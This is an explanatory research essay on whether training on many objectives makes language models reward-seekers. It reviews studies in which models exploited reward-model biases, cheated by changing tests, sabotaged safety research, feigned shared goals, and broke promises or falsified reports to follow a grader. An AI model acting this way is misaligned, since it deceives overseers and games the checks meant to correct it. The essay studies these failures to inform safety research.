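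For each question, they sampled six answers and gave each answer one point for every bias it exploited. A hummus recipe with chocolate and "2.0 cloves of garlic" would get two points, and an ordinary recipe would get none. They then trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to the two lowest, using a single score that added up 46 unrelated criteria.

After this training, the model exploited the 46 biases more often, as well as the 5 that it had only read about. A general aim of pleasing reward models would explain why it exploited those 5, but a separate habit for each of the 46 would not. The researchers also found a single pattern of activity inside the network that appeared when the model quoted a country's population, recommended a film or urged someone to vote. The same pattern appeared when it read the documents describing the biases.

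But the researchers' documents attributed all 52 preferences to a common source, reward models, and for four of every six sampled answers, they instructed the model to get the highest reward-model score it could. The experiment therefore shows that a model can bring many criteria under one aim when it is given their common source, but not that it would discover the connection on its own.

The training method also mattered. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model to imitate high-scoring answers, without contrasting them with low-scoring ones, it exploited the 46 biases more often than before but the 5 others less often. They suggest that some of the imitated answers didn't exploit one of the 5 where they could have, which taught the model not to. So the same criteria led to something like a general aim under one method and something more like a list of habits under another.

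### Several realistic environments

Some flaws get into the training of commercial models by accident. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of *reward hacking*, or earning reward in ways that developers didn't intend. They gave a model documents about reward hacking and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. It was possible to cheat on some of these tasks, and the model learned to do so.

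The model also began to do things that no task had rewarded. It tried to sabotage AI safety research, cooperated with people who had harmful aims, and pretended to share goals that it didn't have. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues point out in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* that this started at about the same point in training as the cheating, which they take as evidence of a broad change in the model's behaviour.

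If a model had learned only a set of rewarded habits, or only a desire for high scores, we wouldn't expect sabotage. Many researchers think that language models learn to imitate many kinds of character from human writing, and that rewarding cheating brings out the kind of character who cheats. Inoculation prompting supports this explanation, because the misbehaviour spread less once the instructions allowed cheating, even though the model still earned reward by cheating. So how the model interpreted the rewarded behaviour seems to have mattered, whatever the number of objectives.

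Adding a second objective, safety training on varied situations, also reduced the misbehaviour, but developers had designed that training to address the problem.

The evidence is mixed on whether models must meet many kinds of loophole to learn a general habit of looking for them. Variety might matter because a model that meets only three kinds can memorise three tricks. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* used four training games, each with a different kind of flaw, and found that models often learned to exploit the flaws. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports many attempts to produce reward hacking in models that anyone can download, some using different mixtures of loopholes. The models learned it very slowly, if at all, unless the instructions told them to look for loopholes. Variety may have little effect if a model hardly ever tries to exploit a loophole.

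### Rewarding good traits

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good behaviour can spread as bad behaviour does. They chose fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and generated conversations to test them in twelve domains, including health, law and engineering. They replaced 5 percent of a model's usual reinforcement learning with these conversations and compared the result with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training. Other runs changed the conversations or the reward.

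| What replaced 5 percent of ordinary training | Result compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Conversations in all twelve domains, with rewards for the traits | Better on 44 of 53 tests, by 9.1 percentage points on average over all 53 |
| The same, without health and science | Better on tests about health |
| Health conversations only, with rewards for beneficial behaviour | Better on 17 of 19 tests outside health, by 11.3 points on average over all 19 |
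| Conversations in all twelve domains, with rewards for general helpfulness and following instructions | No significant improvement on any of 10 representative tests; rewarding the traits significantly improved 7 of them |

In the run that added only health conversations, the model's score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400 on one coding test that is impossible to pass honestly. So good behaviour can spread to new domains even when the added training covers only one. The averages in the table don't show that one domain is better than twelve, because the two runs used different tests.

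The last row comes closest to comparing one objective with many in a language model. The conversations and the amount of training were the same, and only the reward changed, from specific traits to general helpfulness. Rewarding specific traits worked much better. But the two rewards differed in content as well as in the number of criteria, and rewarding truthfulness alone might have worked just as well. Jagadeesh and colleagues used all fifteen traits to build their training conversations, so their results don't show how much using more traits helped.

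Fifteen traits may not be fifteen separate objectives. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared a range of OpenAI models on many tests of alignment, scores on different tests were only weakly correlated, at 0.107 on average. But a single underlying factor accounted for 28 percent of the variation between tests, compared with the 15 to 21 percent expected by chance. If honesty, fairness and caution partly depend on the same tendency in a model, rewarding all three may be closer to training on one objective than on three.

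The trained model also refused more requests on the alignment tests, 23.9 percent against 13.2 percent. The extra refusals don't explain the improvement, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only questions that both models had answered. It is harder to rule out that the model became better at giving graders what they want. It improved on 14 of 16 tests based on real users' conversations, so it wasn't just recognising artificial tests. But the average gain on those tests was only 3.6 points, and graders scored those answers too.

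### Measuring reward-seeking directly

A reward-seeker and a model with the intended goal can get the same test scores. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. The method of Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, has four steps:

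1. Make two copies of a model.
2. Train the first copy on made-up articles and memos according to which OpenAI's automatic grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style.
3. Train the second copy on similar documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and see whether their behaviour follows the grader or the leadership.

Simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt works badly, because models often infer that they are probably being tested and choose whatever they predict the testers want.

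Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four saved versions, or *checkpoints*, of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, then found it couldn't finish the work without it. In some versions of the documents, the grader wanted the task finished and the leadership wanted honesty, and in others these preferences were swapped.

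| | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87 percent of the time even before it read any documents. Believing that its grader rewarded honesty made it honest, although that version of the documents also described the leadership as caring more about finishing the task. The result was similar in a second task, where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

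For coding style, Højmark and colleagues measured the difference in log-odds:

gap = ln[*r*₁/(1 − *r*₁)] − ln[*r*₂/(1 − *r*₂)]

Here *r*₁ is how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it, and *r*₂ is how often it does when the grader prefers the opposite. This scale works better near the extremes than percentages do. A rise from 50 to 59 percent and a rise from 90 to 99 percent are both 9 points, but the first multiplies the odds by about 1.4 and the second by 11. For the promises, the formula gives a gap of about 0.75 at the early checkpoint and 4.2 at the late one.

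The researchers tested three features of style and the six pairings of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law). Each feature and pairing needed two trained copies, so each checkpoint required 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 copies. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, while the gaps between the other authorities changed much less. The growth was clear in some sets and uncertain in others.

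A real training run made a model more of a reward-seeker, at least on the tasks tested. But the checkpoints differ in how much training they had, and the experiment didn't vary the number of training objectives. The increase in reward-seeking might come from the variety of tasks, flawed grading, or simply more practice. The evidence also comes from only one run.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, where solutions earned reward by passing tests. Both models had learned to cheat by changing the tests. On one feature of coding style, the ordinary version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version that had learned to cheat shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the ordinary version and 15 in the cheating version. The made-up documents didn't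 mention the cheating, so these models had apparently become more sensitive to their grader in general.

This counts against the idea that reward-seeking needs many different graders. The added training used one kind of task and one kind of grading, and it still made both models more sensitive to what a grader rewards. However, both models had already had varied training from their developers, and gpt-oss-120b tended to favour what the grader rewards even before it learned to cheat. Varied training may create the tendency and narrow training then strengthen it.

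Researchers have checked the method on models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it usually identified the right authority. The main exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The method compares only the authorities that researchers think to include. If a written specification influenced a model more than its grader did, a comparison between the grader and users wouldn't reveal it.

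### Variety in a mathematical model

The equations in *Physics of RL* do vary the number of training environments. In the simplest case, let *p* be the chance that the model reasons about reward, *R* its average reward when it does, and *L* its average reward when it doesn't. Its expected reward is

*pR* + (1 − *p*)*L*

Training changes a model's tendency to reason about reward at a rate proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)(*R* − *L*), where *p* is the probability that the model reasons about reward, *R* is the reward it earns when it does, and *L* is the reward it earns from its ordinary habits. If *p* is 0.001 and reasoning about reward earns 0.2 more, the product is about 0.0002, so the tendency barely changes at first. Meanwhile, the model's ordinary habits improve, which raises *L* and may eliminate the 0.2 advantage before reward-seeking grows.

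The small pushes can add up across many environments. If a stronger tendency to reason about reward in one environment carries over fully to all the others, the combined push from 1,000 environments is about 1,000 times as large as the push from one, or 0.2. If *p* starts ten times lower, the same push takes about ten times as many environments. In simulations with up to 10,000 environments of varying difficulty and similarity, reward-seeking also needed more environments to take over when it was rarer at the start.

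But many environments can share one objective. A thousand programming problems that all use the same kind of test would count as a thousand environments, even though the model is learning from one criterion. The equations predict an effect of varied tasks but don't separately predict the effect of varied criteria. They also don't describe any real model until someone measures how often it reasons about reward and how well that reasoning carries over.

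### What a controlled comparison would need

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied only the number of training objectives and then tested what the resulting models pursue. Several experiments vary the tasks, but they measure ability, not what the models pursue. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) trained agents on different numbers of layouts and objects. Agents trained with more variety performed almost as well at the start of a new set of tasks as they had at the end of the old one, but they learned less over a long sequence of tasks. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 20,000 artificial problems of four kinds with training on 25,000 real programming problems. Training on the four kinds led to better results in mathematics, which neither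 set covered.

A direct test could start with one language model and sixteen criteria for grading its answers. Each criterion would measure something developers want, such as correct code or clear explanations, and each would have a different known flaw that gives undeserved points. The share of the total reward available through these flaws should be the same in every run. Otherwise, a run with more criteria might offer more to gain from cheating.

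Researchers would then need to separate the number of criteria from the variety of tasks:

| | One kind of task | Sixteen kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion | A | B |
| Sixteen criteria | C | D |

The equations in *Physics of RL* are about the difference between A and B. Whether a plural objective matters depends on the difference between A and C, or between B and D. People who contrast a game-playing agent with a commercial language model are roughly comparing A with D, which mixes the two differences.

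The choice of criteria also matters. If the single criterion were easy to cheat on, one objective would look worse than sixteen for that reason alone. To avoid this, 16 runs could each use a different criterion, another 16 could use four criteria each, with every criterion appearing equally often, and a further 16 could use all sixteen with different random starting points. That makes 48 runs for one kind of task and 96 for both columns of the table.

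With sixteen criteria, the reward would be their average, so each would count for a sixteenth of it. A model might then fail to learn a criterion just because it counted for little. Some longer runs would show whether that explained any difference. Brown and Young's agents with two goals similarly need to be compared with agents that trained for equally long on one goal.

The researchers could test the models by combining the methods of Sheshadri and Højmark. Before training, every model would read about a seventeenth criterion and its flaw, but training would never use that criterion. After training, the three main possibilities should lead to different test results.

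| What the model learned | The seventeenth criterion's flaw | Two copies with opposite beliefs about the grader | Work it believes nobody will grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended goals | Ignores it | Behave alike | Does it properly |
| A habit for each criterion | Ignores it | Behave alike | Still exploits the flaws it practised |
| Reward-seeking | Exploits it | Each follows its grader | May do it badly, or carry on as if someone were grading |

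The documents about graders might encourage reward-seeking, as they may have done in Sheshadri's experiment. This would affect all the runs, but if it made nearly every model a reward-seeker, it could hide a difference between the runs. A few runs without the documents would help to check for this.

These tests still couldn't distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking, because both would do what they believe the grader rewards. Even if sixteen criteria clearly produced more reward-seeking than one, researchers would need a different experiment to find out why the models sought reward.
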